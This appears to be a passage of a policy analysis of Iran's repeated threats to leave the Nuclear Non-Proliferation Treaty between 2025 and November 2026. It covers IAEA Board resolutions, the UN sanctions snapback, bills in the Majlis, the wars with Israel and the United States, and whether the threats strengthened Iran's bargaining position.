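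The case mainly concerned old activities. The IAEA Board's resolution, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), listed three places where Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities: Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad. The agency had concluded that the three sites were part of a structured secret programme that lasted until the early 2000s. Iran had never credibly explained the uranium particles that inspectors found at undeclared sites, or disclosed where the remaining material and equipment had gone.

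The Board also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons. This was weaker than a finding that Iran had diverted material, but still serious because the purpose of the safeguards agreement is to detect diversion.

A finding of noncompliance calls for a report to the Security Council, but the Board put off deciding when to send one. Iranian ministers had said since 2019 that a referral to the Council might make Iran leave the NPT, and the Board had condemned Iran without yet making one.

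Iran first responded to the resolution by expanding its programme. Iran International reported that the foreign ministry and the atomic energy organisation called the resolution political and announced that Iran had ordered a new enrichment facility.

### A withdrawal bill under bombardment

Israel began bombing Iran the next day, saying that Iran was on the verge of building a nuclear weapon. The attacks lasted until 24 June. The United States also bombed the underground enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz and hit tunnels at Esfahan. Grossi's September report to the Board, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), lists seven damaged facilities that had held nuclear material, as well as the unfinished heavy-water reactor near Arak, which had held none.

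On 15 June Meysam Zahourian, a deputy, announced an expedited bill that would require the government to leave the treaty under Article X. Shafaq News' *Exit on table* (2025) reported that he called it a legal countermeasure.

The foreign ministry confirmed the bill the next day without endorsing it. Its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said the government had to enforce what parliament passed, but the proposal was "just being prepared" and the ministry would coordinate with parliament later. He also repeated that Iran opposed developing nuclear weapons. President Pezeshkian said the same day that such weapons were against a religious edict by the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei. The Express Tribune's *Iran mulls NPT exit as lawmakers draft new bill, says foreign ministry* (2025), a Reuters story, also reports that a deputy described the bill as at the initial stages of the legal process.

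Iran weakened its threat to leave the treaty by denying that it would build a nuclear weapon, since other governments feared an exit mainly because a weapon might follow. But threatening to build one during Israel's bombing campaign would have supported Israel's stated reason for the attacks. Baghaei kept withdrawal under discussion and left parliament responsible for it.

In these reports, neither Baghaei nor Zahourian demanded anything in return for dropping the bill, such as a ceasefire or a promise of no further attacks. Israel and the United States therefore had no reason to think that stopping their attacks would keep Iran in the treaty.

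### The law that Iran did pass

Parliament passed a different law in late June. Of the 223 deputies present, 221 voted to suspend cooperation with the IAEA, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency* (2025). The Guardian Council approved the law and Pezeshkian signed it on 2 July. His signature is weak evidence of his own view, because Article 123 of the constitution requires the president to sign laws that have completed the legal process.

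The law ordered the government to suspend all cooperation with the IAEA under the NPT and its safeguards until "certain conditions are met, including ensuring the security of the ..." (Tasnim, quoted in The National, 2025). Stimson Center's *Iran Begins Nuclear Standoff by Suspending Cooperation with IAEA* says the law banned new surveillance cameras, access for inspectors and reporting to the agency. The Supreme National Security Council would decide when the security condition had been met.

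The IAEA could not meet the main condition, protection from further attacks, because only Israel and the United States could promise not to bomb again. The condition was also vague enough for the council to declare it met whenever that suited Iran. The 2025 law gave the council control over nearly all inspections and set no deadline, whereas the 2020 law had set deadlines and left ordinary inspections in place.

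Controlling inspectors' access gave Iran a more convenient form of leverage than withdrawing from the treaty. The council could admit inspectors to one site, bar them from another, and reverse either decision within a day. By staying in the treaty, Iran also kept its right to complain, as a self-described member in good standing, that Israel and the United States had attacked inspected sites.

On 3 July Abbas Araghchi, the foreign minister, wrote on X that Iran remained committed to the NPT and its safeguards agreement. He was answering the German foreign ministry, which had urged Iran to reverse the suspension, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025). He also said that inspections would now need the Supreme National Security Council's approval, which is hard to reconcile with that commitment. In August Grossi told Iran that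 it could not suspend the agreement "under any circumstances".

The Stimson Center says that Iran expelled the inspectors on 4 July, but the IAEA says that it had decided by the end of June to withdraw them for their safety. The IAEA's account is more reliable because it concerns the agency's own decision, though the new law would have left the inspectors with little to do.

### The missing uranium

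Iran had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the strikes began, according to the IAEA (Davenport, 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Weapons grade is about 90 per cent. Iran could in theory make a bomb directly from the 60 per cent material, but the device would be large and unwieldy (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Iran would be more likely to enrich the material further, which would take little additional work if it still had working centrifuges.

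In August the E3 put Iran's stock of highly enriched uranium at more than nine "significant quantities". One significant quantity, the agency's unit for such stocks, is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make a nuclear device.

The uranium's location was unclear. On 13 June Araghchi told the agency that Iran would take "special measures" to protect its nuclear equipment and materials. Grossi answered the same day that Iran had to declare any transfer of material out of an inspected facility. Davenport thinks Iran probably moved the stock to tunnels at Esfahan that were too deep for American bombs to destroy. The strikes hit the tunnel entrance, so Iran may not have been able to reach the uranium. Araghchi said in September that the atomic energy organisation was still working out whether it could reach the material.

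The IAEA aims to verify highly enriched uranium once a month, so that a state cannot make a weapon before anyone notices. On 30 July it warned Iran that the check was overdue. By 3 September inspectors had not seen the material for more than two and a half months. In that time Iran had sent no accounting reports or updated facility designs, and had let inspectors into only one safeguarded facility, the Bushehr power plant. The agency was following events at the other sites through commercial satellite images.

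Inspectors had also never seen an enrichment plant that Iran declared just before the war. The agency planned to visit it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. In November the agency still did not know the plant's precise location, whether the strikes had damaged it or whether it held nuclear material.

Iran negotiated over access during the summer. In a draft it sent on 14 August, it proposed that the agency request inspections of undamaged sites case by case. For damaged sites, Iran would submit a report within a month of completing the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate again. Grossi rejected this the next day and asked for special reports on the enriched uranium. Iran also barred two inspectors who had taken pages describing the Fordow plant back to Vienna in May. The agency called that an oversight and said the pages did not endanger the plant's security.

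Inspectors returned to Bushehr on 27 and 28 August. Iran was restoring a small part of the access it was already required to give and asking to negotiate over the rest. With most inspections already stopped, the E3 had less to lose from Iran leaving the treaty. But withdrawal would still have ended Iran's legal duty to account for the uranium, which was the agency's main basis for demanding to see it.

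### The E3 hear the threat and go ahead

The threat over snapback became more public in July. On 23 July Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, told reporters at the United Nations that restoring the sanctions could lead Iran to leave the NPT, according to PBS News' *Iranian negotiator threatens to exit nuclear treaty if sanctions are reimposed* (2025). Two days later he and other foreign ministry officials met the E3 in Istanbul. Western diplomats told Iran International that the Iranian side repeated the warning privately at the meeting, according to *Iran tells E3 it may leave nuclear treaty if sanctions return* (2025).

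The private message suggests that Iran wanted to influence the E3, not only to impress voters at home. But both in private and in public, Iran said only that it "could" or "may" leave. Takht-Ravanchi also said that leaving would not mean building weapons.

The Arms Control Association thought Iran might face less blowback than before if it left the treaty, because its inspected facilities had come under illegal attack. That should have made the threat more believable, but the threat did not persuade the E3 to hold back.

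The three foreign ministers replied in a letter to the UN secretary-general and the president of the Security Council, dated 8 August and published in the UK government's *Iran nuclear* (2025). They wrote that the recent threats to leave the NPT "call into question Iran's commitment to a peaceful nuclear programme". In arguing for snapback, they cited these threats, which were meant to deter it, and Iran's refusal of inspections as reasons for the Council to keep dealing with Iran's nuclear programme.

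The letter also described an offer that the E3 had made in July. They would extend Resolution 2231 for a limited time, and the snapback procedure with it, if Iran took three steps:

- resume negotiations, including with the United States;
- comply with its obligations to the IAEA;
- address concerns about its highly enriched uranium.

Britain, France and Germany would start snapback if Iran did not accept their offer or reach another diplomatic solution by the end of August 2025. Iran had not replied by 8 August.

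The offer would have postponed the danger for Iran without removing it, because the E3 would have kept the power to restore sanctions after 18 October. Iran would also have had to negotiate with the United States, which had bombed it weeks earlier, and disclose the location of uranium that its enemies might want to bomb. The second step, however, required only what Iran was already obliged to do, and the E3 had little reason to let their strongest means of pressure lapse while 441 kilograms of uranium was unaccounted for.

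The E3 notified the Security Council on 28 August. In a statement published by the German Federal Foreign Office, they said that Iran had not satisfactorily met their requirements and that they would use the next 30 days to keep talking. In a further statement, published the next day by the German Mission to the UN, they said that the extension was still on offer.

The Iranian Foreign Ministry (2025) called the notification unlawful, arguing that the E3 had bypassed the deal's dispute procedure. Amir Saeid Iravani, Iran's ambassador to the UN, said the E3 were demanding upfront what should be the outcome of negotiations, according to a Reuters story carried by The Express Tribune. He asked for a short extension with no conditions. Russia and China had drafted a similar six-month extension, until 18 April 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). The Council did not adopt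 it.

### A bill that was always nearly ready

Manouchehr Mottaki, a deputy and former foreign minister, said that parliament had its "finger on the trigger" and needed "only 24 hours" to approve withdrawal, according to the Arms Control Association's *European Countries Move to Restore UN Sanctions on Iran*. The rules for urgency bills make his timetable possible, at least for the parliamentary stage.

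In early September 2025, the Majlis seemed about to try to use those rules. Abbas Goudarzi, the spokesman for its Presiding Board, said that it would take up a triple-urgency bill to leave the NPT and end cooperation with the IAEA. Members of the Guardian Council would attend so that they could rule on the bill at once, and deputies could vote on its principles and details the same day. Iran International's *Iran’s parliament to debate urgent bill on quitting NPT* (2025) gave the date as Sunday 7 September.

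Alireza Salimi, another member of the same board, had already denied it. He said on the Saturday that the bill was not final and that the committee would instead report on Iran's response to snapback, according to Eghtesad Online's *Iranian MP says that NPT exit plan has not been finalized yet* (2025). Two weeks later Hossein Ali Hajideligani, a deputy, said that the review was complete and the motion was ready for a vote, but no vote followed. He also insisted that leaving the treaty was more than a slogan or a verbal threat, according to Eghtesad Online's *MP* (2025).

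The deputies' interest in a bomb had grown since the previous autumn. Iran International reported that on 22 September, 71 of them, about a quarter of the Majlis, asked the Supreme National Security Council and the heads of the three branches of government to review the defence doctrine, compared with 39 in 2024. They argued that Khamenei's edict covered the use of nuclear weapons but not building or storing them as a deterrent.

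Iranian officials disagreed publicly about who would decide on an exit. Eslami had put parliament first in 2024. Some deputies now said that parliament could act alone, while Ali Akbar Salehi, Eslami's predecessor, said the decision belonged to the Supreme Leader. On 9 September Fatemeh Mohajerani, the government's spokeswoman, said that all the authorities would have to agree. According to Shafaq News' *Iran* (2025), she also disclosed that ministers and deputies had discussed the matter in a closed session. Such disagreement suits a government that wants to keep a threat alive, because no one has to explain why it isn't carried out. It also gave the E3 another reason to doubt that a deputy's "24 hours" meant anything.

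### The Cairo arrangement

On the day Mohajerani spoke, Araghchi and Grossi reached an arrangement in Cairo for resuming inspections. They did not publish the text, and they described it differently. Grossi said that it gave a "clear understanding of the procedures for inspections" and was fully in line with the safeguards agreement. Araghchi told Iranian television that the nature of access was still to be discussed, based on reports that Iran would issue.

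Araghchi described terms similar to those in Iran's rejected August draft, with reports first and access to the bombed sites later. If he was right, Iran had promised much less than Grossi implied. The Europeans thought the agreement insufficient because it set no dates for that access, and they also wanted information about the uranium.

Even so, Cairo was the closest Iran came to offering something in return for restraint. Araghchi later cited it as proof of good faith. He said that Iran and France had made progress on a framework for extending snapback, but that France could not get American approval. Pezeshkian also blamed Washington for rejecting understandings with the Europeans. The E3 said that Iran had never engaged seriously. Both sides had an interest in blaming the other, and without the text of the proposals it is impossible to say how close they came to an agreement.

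On 19 September the Security Council voted on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. Only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia supported it. A resolution needs nine votes, so this one failed without a veto.

### The sanctions return and Iran stays

On 26 September, two days before the sanctions came back, President Pezeshkian told reporters that restoring them was "unfair, unjust, and illegal", but that Iran would not leave the NPT in response. His statement carried more weight than anything members of parliament had said that month because the president chairs the Supreme National Security Council, although Khamenei could have overruled him.

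Pezeshkian said that Iran would stay in the treaty even though the sanctions were returning, and so gave up an argument that Iran had used in 2020. Iran still held that snapback was legally void, and it could have claimed that the old sanctions had not really returned and that its condition for leaving remained unmet.

The reimposed UN sanctions took effect on 28 September 2025. Iran said it would suspend the Cairo arrangement on inspections with the International Atomic Energy Agency, but did not make clear what this meant in practice. It sent no notice of withdrawal under Article X of the treaty.

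The Majlis met in closed session the same day. Mehdi Koochakzadeh, a hardline deputy, complained afterwards that Speaker Ghalibaf had blocked a proposal to discuss leaving the treaty, according to Iran International. Ghalibaf had argued for the 2020 law against a reluctant government, so moderation alone is unlikely to explain his resistance. Another deputy, Shahbaz Hasanpour, said that the Supreme National Security Council would decide and parliament would state its position afterwards, the outlet reported.

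On 29 September the national security committee had a draft bill on leaving the treaty, but it was not yet on the agenda. Rezaei, the committee's spokesman, said that Iran had gained nothing from membership and had no reason to stay, according to Eghtesad Online (2025). He rejected Pezeshkian's promise, saying that the president could not impose his opinion on parliament. But he also said that leaving would require a national consensus. A president opposed to leaving could presumably prevent such a consensus.

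The draft may have had a basic legal flaw. According to Adnkronos' *Iran, Parliament takes first steps for NPT withdrawal* (2025), it would have required the government to notify the IAEA's Board of Governors. This alone would not have started the notice period, because Article X requires notice to the other parties and the Security Council. Adnkronos may have simplified the draft, but if not, the error suggests that nobody had prepared it for immediate use.

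Goudarzi said the committee would study both withdrawal and the possible pursuit of an atomic weapon, in coordination with other branches of the state (Iran International, *Iran's parliament to review NPT exit and atomic bomb plan*, 2025). The next day Vahid Ahmadi, a committee member, said that the discussions needed "greater precision" and that there was no final decision (The Caspian Post, *Iran Suspends IAEA Cooperation but Has Not Yet Decided on NPT Exit*, 2025). Araghchi, like Pezeshkian, opposed leaving and wanted to keep negotiating (Ghana News Agency).

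The government's position was settled by 15 October, when Eslami said that "leaving the NPT is not on the agenda", according to Iran International's *Iran says no plan to leave Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2025). He also complained that the IAEA had failed to condemn the attacks on Iran's nuclear sites.

### The November resolution

On 20 November the IAEA Board told Iran to comply "fully and without qualification" with its safeguards agreement and to account for its enriched uranium. Britain, France, Germany and the United States sponsored the resolution, which passed with 19 votes in favour, three against (China, Niger and Russia) and 12 abstentions.

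Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, said the resolution would have consequences. Araghchi then announced that Iran had formally notified the agency that the Cairo arrangement was over. This changed little, because Iran had already declared the arrangement void and the agency had reported on 12 November that Iran had done nothing to implement it.

The Majlis revived the exit threat in the following days. Amir Hayat-Moghaddam of the national security committee said on 22 November that suspending or leaving the NPT was "on the table" and that a final decision could come by Tuesday, according to Iran International. The same day, Rezaei announced a six-article draft bill of nuclear, legal and defence countermeasures. Neither man offered to drop these plans in return for anything. The Board had already voted, and Araghchi was writing on X that Iran was "not the party seeking another crisis".

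The Tuesday in question was 25 November. Iran gave no notice of withdrawal then or in the remaining weeks of the year.

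## Iran's threats during and after the 2026 war

On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States began bombing Tehran and other Iranian cities. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and at American bases in the region, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route out of the Persian Gulf. Iran and the United States signed a memorandum to end the war in June, but were exchanging fire again three weeks later. The people who could order a withdrawal from the NPT also changed. By September, Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026) called Ali Khamenei Iran's late Supreme Leader, so the final say had passed to his successor. Mohsen Rezaei, a former commander of the Revolutionary Guards, was by then secretary of the Supreme National Security Council. President Pezeshkian and Foreign Minister Araghchi, who had opposed leaving in 2025,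 were still in office.

### A bill without a parliament

Deputies returned to the subject of withdrawal four weeks into the war. On 27 March Ebrahim Rezaei, the spokesman for the Majlis national security committee (and a different man from Mohsen Rezaei), wrote on X that staying in the treaty was meaningless. The next day another deputy, Malek Shariati, announced a bill called "Support for the Nuclear Rights of the Iranian Nation". According to Iran International's *Bill to quit NPT, overhaul nuclear policy submitted in Iran* (2026), it had three parts:

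- withdrawal from the NPT;
- repeal of the law governing Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal;
- support for a new international pact with friendly countries on peaceful nuclear technology.

Repealing the law on the 2015 deal would have changed little, since Iran had long abandoned the deal's limits and the UN sanctions were back.

The proposed pact raised a harder problem because Iran's most likely partners, Russia and China, are parties to the NPT. If Iran had left the treaty, they could not lawfully have supplied it with nuclear material without new inspections. Only countries outside the treaty, such as Pakistan, are exempt from that rule, and they have much less to sell.

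Iranian media reported that the bill would have triple urgency. Even this expedited procedure requires a sitting of the full chamber, but the Majlis had not convened since the bombing began, and it was unclear when it would.

Fada Hossein Maleki, a member of the national security committee, called the strikes an "opportune moment" to start reconsidering Iran's international commitments, according to Flatoff. Neither Maleki nor Shariati was reported to have offered to drop the bill in return for a ceasefire. The bill was therefore a reprisal, like the one deputies announced during Israel's bombardment in June 2025, and it gave the United States and Israel no reason to stop their strikes.

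The foreign ministry's response was also much the same as in 2025. Its spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, confirmed on 28 March that the bill existed and called membership "a matter of genuine discussion" among the public and in parliament. He added that Iran had never sought nuclear weapons and did not seek them now.

### Iran at the Review Conference

While the bill was pending, Iran's diplomats were preparing for the NPT Review Conference, where the parties examine how the treaty is working. It ran in New York from 27 April to 22 May. After the war started, Iran submitted five working papers, which Flatoff took as a sign that it still planned to take part.

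Iran took part in the conference, which chose it as one of dozens of vice-presidents, a largely ceremonial post. American and Iranian representatives clashed on the opening day over that choice and over Iran's nuclear programme.

Iran may still have been considering withdrawal when it took part in the review conference. Even if the government had given notice on the day Shariati announced his bill, Iran would have remained a party until 28 June, five weeks after the conference closed. But a government about to leave has little reason to write proposals for the treaty's future. Membership also gave Iran full rights at the conference to complain about attacks on nuclear sites that the IAEA was supposed to be inspecting. Iran could block any final document it disliked, because review conferences adopt them by consensus.

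### The June memorandum

Presidents Trump and Pezeshkian signed the memorandum of understanding on 17 June, according to Arms Control Association's *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*. (Xinhua dates it to 18 June.) American officials read its 14 paragraphs aloud to reporters, and Axios' *READ* (2026) cautions that the resulting transcript may be inexact. Its main terms were:

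- The two governments declared the war over. Iran would open the Strait of Hormuz and the United States would lift its naval blockade.
- They would negotiate a final nuclear deal within 60 days, or longer if both agreed. In the meantime the United States would waive sanctions so that Iran could sell oil.
- Iran affirmed that it would not develop nuclear weapons. The two sides left uranium enrichment to the final deal.
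- The United States committed itself to ending all its sanctions on Iran and those of the UN. As part of a final deal, it would also draw up a plan with "regional partners" for $300 billion of reconstruction and development.

Reports differ on how far the United States and Iran had agreed on what to do with Iran's enriched uranium. JNS's *Senior US official reveals text of Iran MOU for first time* lists a requirement that Iran dilute the stock under IAEA supervision. PBS's *What's in the agreement to end the U.S. war in Iran* reports that the two countries had 60 days to reach an agreement on the stock.

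Iran's pledge not to develop nuclear weapons repeated its promise under Article II of the NPT. This time Iran made the pledge directly to the United States, so it did not depend on Iran's staying in the treaty, but it did depend on the memorandum, which soon proved fragile.

Osmonbekov (2026), in *'Iran just basically put its wish list into this'*, argued that the memorandum gave Iran a free pass on its NPT violations until a final deal. That fairly describes the interim period, when Iran could sell oil before the two sides had agreed on enrichment. But diluting the uranium under IAEA supervision would have required Iran to show it to inspectors, which the agency had been demanding under the safeguards agreement for a year without success. If Iran had carried out that part, the memorandum would have restored some of the access that the treaty was failing to secure.

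Trump said that if the agreement was broken, "we go back to bombing". Over the following months, Iranian officials increasingly presented withdrawal from the NPT as their answer to that threat.

### A threat made on the day of an attack

On 8 July Ebrahim Rezaei told the Iranian news agency Fars that Iran's options if the United States attacked again included leaving the NPT, changing its nuclear doctrine and closing the Bab el-Mandeb Strait at the mouth of the Red Sea. Withdrawal would "probably" go on the agenda, and parliament was ready to discuss it, according to Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026).

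Early that morning, US Central Command had announced that it had attacked Iran again, hitting more than 80 targets in response to Iranian attacks on merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Iranian media reported that the strikes, in three southern provinces, killed at least nine members of Iran's forces and two fishermen. Iran responded the same day by striking American military targets in Bahrain and Kuwait. Trump told reporters in Ankara that he believed the memorandum was "over", but said negotiations would continue.

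If Rezaei meant any American attack, the United States met his condition the same day, and Iran did not leave the treaty. If he meant a return to full-scale war, he did not say how large an attack would have to be, and an American planner could reasonably have concluded that striking 80 targets would not trigger withdrawal. Missiles also gave Iran a quicker response than a withdrawal notice, which takes three months to take effect.

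### August: back to economic pressure

The 60-day negotiating period ended on 17 August without a final agreement. About a week later, DW reported that deputies were again calling for withdrawal from the treaty. One of them, Ghasem Ravanbakhsh, said a proposal had been submitted and was under consideration. Ebrahim Rezaei now called leaving the "best response" to increased American economic pressure.

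In July he had linked withdrawal to military attack, and seven weeks later he linked it to economic pressure. Washington could learn little from him about what would keep Iran in the treaty. Rahman Ghahremanpour, a Tehran-based analyst, told DW that the idea of withdrawal had come up many times but had never become government policy. He also saw significant legal and political obstacles and no full consensus inside Iran.

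### The Board reports Iran to the Security Council

On 9 September the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the UN Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. The United States and the E3 proposed the resolution, which passed by 23 votes to three, with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against.

The Board had found Iran in noncompliance with its safeguards agreement on 12 June 2025 but had put off reporting it. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) dates the finding to June 2026, but the September resolution cites the 2025 text. In June 2026 the Board told Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it. Iran had not done so, according to *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. The agency believed more than 200 of the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium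 enriched to 60 per cent remained at one site. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, told the Board that the agency's inability to check the bombed plants and their material was "a matter of serious proliferation concern".

Foreign Minister Zarif had said in January 2020 that Iran would leave the treaty if it was referred to the Security Council. He meant a referral by the Europeans under the 2015 deal, while this one came from the IAEA Board under the agency's statute. The stricter account of Iran's position also required the old UN sanctions to return, and in the European view both events had now happened. Iran could still argue that the snapback of those sanctions was void, but in Zarif's simpler version a referral was enough.

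Iran did not give notice of withdrawal. Two days before the vote it had warned that it would retaliate if the resolution passed, but the first reaction from its mission to the IAEA did not mention retaliation. The mission called the resolution political and complained that the Board had adopted it without consensus. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the agency, called the resolution "dangerous and entirely counterproductive" and said that the military strikes had made safe access to the sites impossible.

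Iran held back partly because the referral threatened it with much less in 2026 than it would have in 2020. When the Board reported Iran in 2006, Russia and China let the Security Council impose sanctions. This time they joined Iran in a statement that the decision to report it "lacks a legal basis", and either of them could veto a new resolution. The older sanctions were already back. Leaving the treaty over the referral would have exposed Iran to serious danger to protest a step with few immediate consequences, and it would have embarrassed Russia and China, which had just sided with Iran in the vote.

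Iran also had fewer ways left to retaliate short of leaving the treaty, having already cancelled the Cairo arrangement and shut inspectors out of the bombed sites. It still occasionally admitted inspectors to undamaged sites such as the Bushehr power plant, but Russia, which supplies Bushehr's fuel, would not have welcomed a dispute about safeguards there.

The government instead made a conditional offer to restore inspections. On 24 September Pezeshkian told Fox News that "we are willing to submit ourselves to verification", but only as part of a diplomatic agreement. Wells Griffith, the American ambassador to the IAEA, had already given the Western response to that position, saying on behalf of the four sponsors that safeguards obligations "are not optional".

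### What Mohsen Rezaei wanted

On 19 September Al Jazeera published an interview with Mohsen Rezaei, the council secretary. He said Iran had not decided whether to leave the NPT and that the decision would depend on Washington's behaviour. He also said Iran remained committed to Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. "However, we do not know what will happen in the future," he added.

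Rezaei then said it was in Washington's interest to accept Iran's conditions for ending the war. The conditions he named were an end to hostilities on all fronts, the release of frozen Iranian assets and the lifting of the naval blockade. Qatari and Pakistani mediators had received Iran's conditions for negotiations.

Rezaei came closer to a complete bargaining offer than any of the deputies had. He was close to the people making the decision, and he named steps the United States could take while raising the possibility of withdrawal. But he did not promise that Iran would stay in the treaty if the United States took those steps. The reference to Khamenei's decree offered some reassurance, though less than it had while Khamenei was alive, since a new leader could issue a different ruling.

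Iran's contacts with Washington continued. Araghchi dealt indirectly with US envoy Steve Witkoff at the UN General Assembly on 21 September, and told reporters four days later that Iran had presented a plan. The Arms Control Association still described the diplomacy as stalled.

### The September bill and the instruction from above

The day after Rezaei's interview appeared, the deputy Hossein Ali Hajideligani submitted another withdrawal bill to the Presiding Board, again with triple urgency. He had declared a withdrawal motion ready for a vote in September 2025. According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, he argued that after attacks in two stages, staying in the treaty brought Iran only harm.

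The same report carries a blunt reply from Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the national security committee. Ardestani said that Iran would not leave, and attributed this to "the directives of higher officials". He gave his own reasons as well:

- Iran should leave only once it possessed a nuclear weapon.
- Announcing withdrawal, or even debating it in parliament, could impose further costs on the country.
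- An announcement could push China and Russia away from Iran to varying degrees.

If Ardestani was right about the directives, people above parliament had already decided the matter, at least for the time being. He didn't name them, and a deputy who opposes a bill has a motive to say that the leadership opposes it too. His account is also hard to reconcile with Mohsen Rezaei's claim that Iran was undecided. The two statements would make sense together if the leadership had ruled out leaving for now but wanted Washington to believe that Iran might still leave. In that case, Ardestani weakened the threat by describing the policy openly.

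His first reason was potentially more damaging. A state that builds a weapon while still in the treaty breaks Article II, and North Korea at least announced its withdrawal before its first test. If Iran's adversaries took Ardestani's sequence as policy, they could not treat Iran's continued membership as a sign of restraint, and might suspect that Iran was staying because it was not ready to leave.

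The bill was still pending after his remarks. Israel National News' *Iranian official* (2026) reported that in late September Ali Nikzad, a deputy speaker and therefore a member of the Presiding Board, said parliament would consider a withdrawal proposal. When asked on 4 October whether the bill was leverage, Baghaei neither confirmed nor denied it. According to Sputnik's Persian service, he complained that other states had attacked Iran and assassinated its scientists even though it had fully kept its obligations.

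### From sanctions to attack

At the end of October, Mohsen Rezaei suggested that Iran could leave the NPT if military hostilities against it resumed. In earlier years, officials of similar or higher rank had linked the same threat to other events.

| Date | Who made the threat | Event that could lead to exit | Whether it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 to January 2020 | President Rouhani and Foreign Minister Zarif | Referral to the Security Council, on some accounts with the return of UN sanctions | Sanctions returned in September 2025; the IAEA Board reported Iran in September 2026 |
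| July 2025 | Deputy foreign minister Gharibabadi | Return of UN sanctions | Yes, in September 2025 |
| July 2026 | Committee spokesman Ebrahim Rezaei | A new American attack | American strikes took place the same day |
| Around 1 November 2026 | Council secretary Mohsen Rezaei | Resumed hostilities | Still hypothetical on 23 November |

By the autumn of 2026 the E3 had completed snapback and the Board had voted for a referral, so another bombing campaign was the main harm that Iran's adversaries could still inflict or withhold. As the condition attached to Iran's threat changed, so did its audience. In 2020 and 2025 Iran was addressing three European governments that wanted to preserve the treaty and had no plans to attack. In late 2026 it was addressing the United States, and by implication Israel, which had attacked it twice.

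New strikes on nuclear sites would fit the wording of Article X, but strikes like those of July, which hit coastal targets in a dispute over shipping, are more doubtful grounds for withdrawal.

The new condition makes the threat somewhat easier to believe, because leaving adds less danger for a state already under attack. But even if Iran gave notice the day after bombing resumed, it would remain bound by the treaty for three more months, longer than the entire June 2025 war. Its enemies could keep bombing during that time and cite the withdrawal notice as justification.

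Rezaei left the threshold as vague as Ebrahim Rezaei had in July. "Hostilities" could mean a single exchange of fire in the Strait or a campaign like the one that began in February. The vagueness may make an adversary more cautious, and it also lets Iran stay in the treaty after a limited strike without appearing to back down.

### The position in November 2026

Euronews reported on 13 November that the American midterm elections seemed to have made a new full-scale attack less likely for the moment. On Mohsen Rezaei's terms, that also made withdrawal from the treaty less likely. The debate inside Iran continued, and it now covered nuclear doctrine as well as the treaty.

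Supporters of a change claimed public support. Mohsen Rezaei said that more than half of Iranians wanted a new nuclear doctrine, according to the Russian state news site Vesti.ru. In Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), a senior deputy named Qashqavi made a similar claim about leaving the treaty and questioned its relevance after the attacks on Iran's nuclear facilities. Such statements are weak evidence of public opinion, but they are useful in bargaining because a government's threat to leave looks more credible if its own people seem to want it.

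The foreign ministry's statements were calmer. On 15 November it said that Iran would keep meeting its obligations as long as it was a member, and that the competent authorities would decide whether to leave, according to Sputnik's Arabic service. The implication that Iran was already meeting its obligations is hard to accept, since the IAEA Board had reported it two months earlier for failing to do so.

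On 23 November, the committee's chairman, Ebrahim Azizi, said that the Majlis was ready to legislate once the leadership decided to leave. The same day, Baghaei told reporters that no such decision had reached the foreign ministry. According to Vesti.az, a news site in Azerbaijan, he said he was aware of the debate in the media, among experts and in society, and that the ministry respected the different views. Several headlines presented his remarks as a statement that Iran had not decided, but he spoke only about what the ministry had been told. The difference has little practical effect while the ministry has no instruction to send a notice.

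A reporter also asked Baghaei whether Iran needed Moscow's and Beijing's consent to change its nuclear doctrine. Trump had said that he talked with Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen about keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon. Baghaei replied that Tehran naturally consulted both countries, but that "Iran's friends" knew it made its own decisions on national security, Sputnik's Chinese service reported. Ardestani had warned in September that Iran could lose some Russian and Chinese support if it announced withdrawal, and Baghaei did not address that risk in his answer.

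As of late November, Iran had still not given notice of withdrawal. If it had done so on the day Azizi and Baghaei spoke, it would have remained a party to the NPT until 23 February 2027.

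## Whether the threats strengthened Iran's position

In 2020, while Iran was warning it might leave the NPT, other governments did roughly what it wanted. In 2025 they did the opposite, and most of what followed in 2026 also went against Iran. Iran stayed in the treaty throughout. On 10 November 2026 it still said it had not suspended its commitments, according to Grenada Chronicle's *Iran backs nuclear treaty even as hardliners raise prospect of bomb* (2026).

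| Episode | Iran's demand | Response | Did Iran leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2020 | No referral to the Security Council | The E3 extended the deadlines and made no referral | No |
| Autumn 2020 | No return of UN sanctions at American request | The other parties to the deal rejected the American claim | No |
| June 2025 | None attached to the exit bill | Israel and the United States bombed until 24 June | No |
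| September 2025 | No snapback | The E3 let the sanctions return | No |
| 2026 | No new American attack; at other times, less economic pressure | American strikes in July; IAEA Board report to the Security Council in September | No |

Iran's threats may not have caused the results from 2020. Governments may do what Iran demands because they fear it will leave the treaty, or because they already wanted the same thing.

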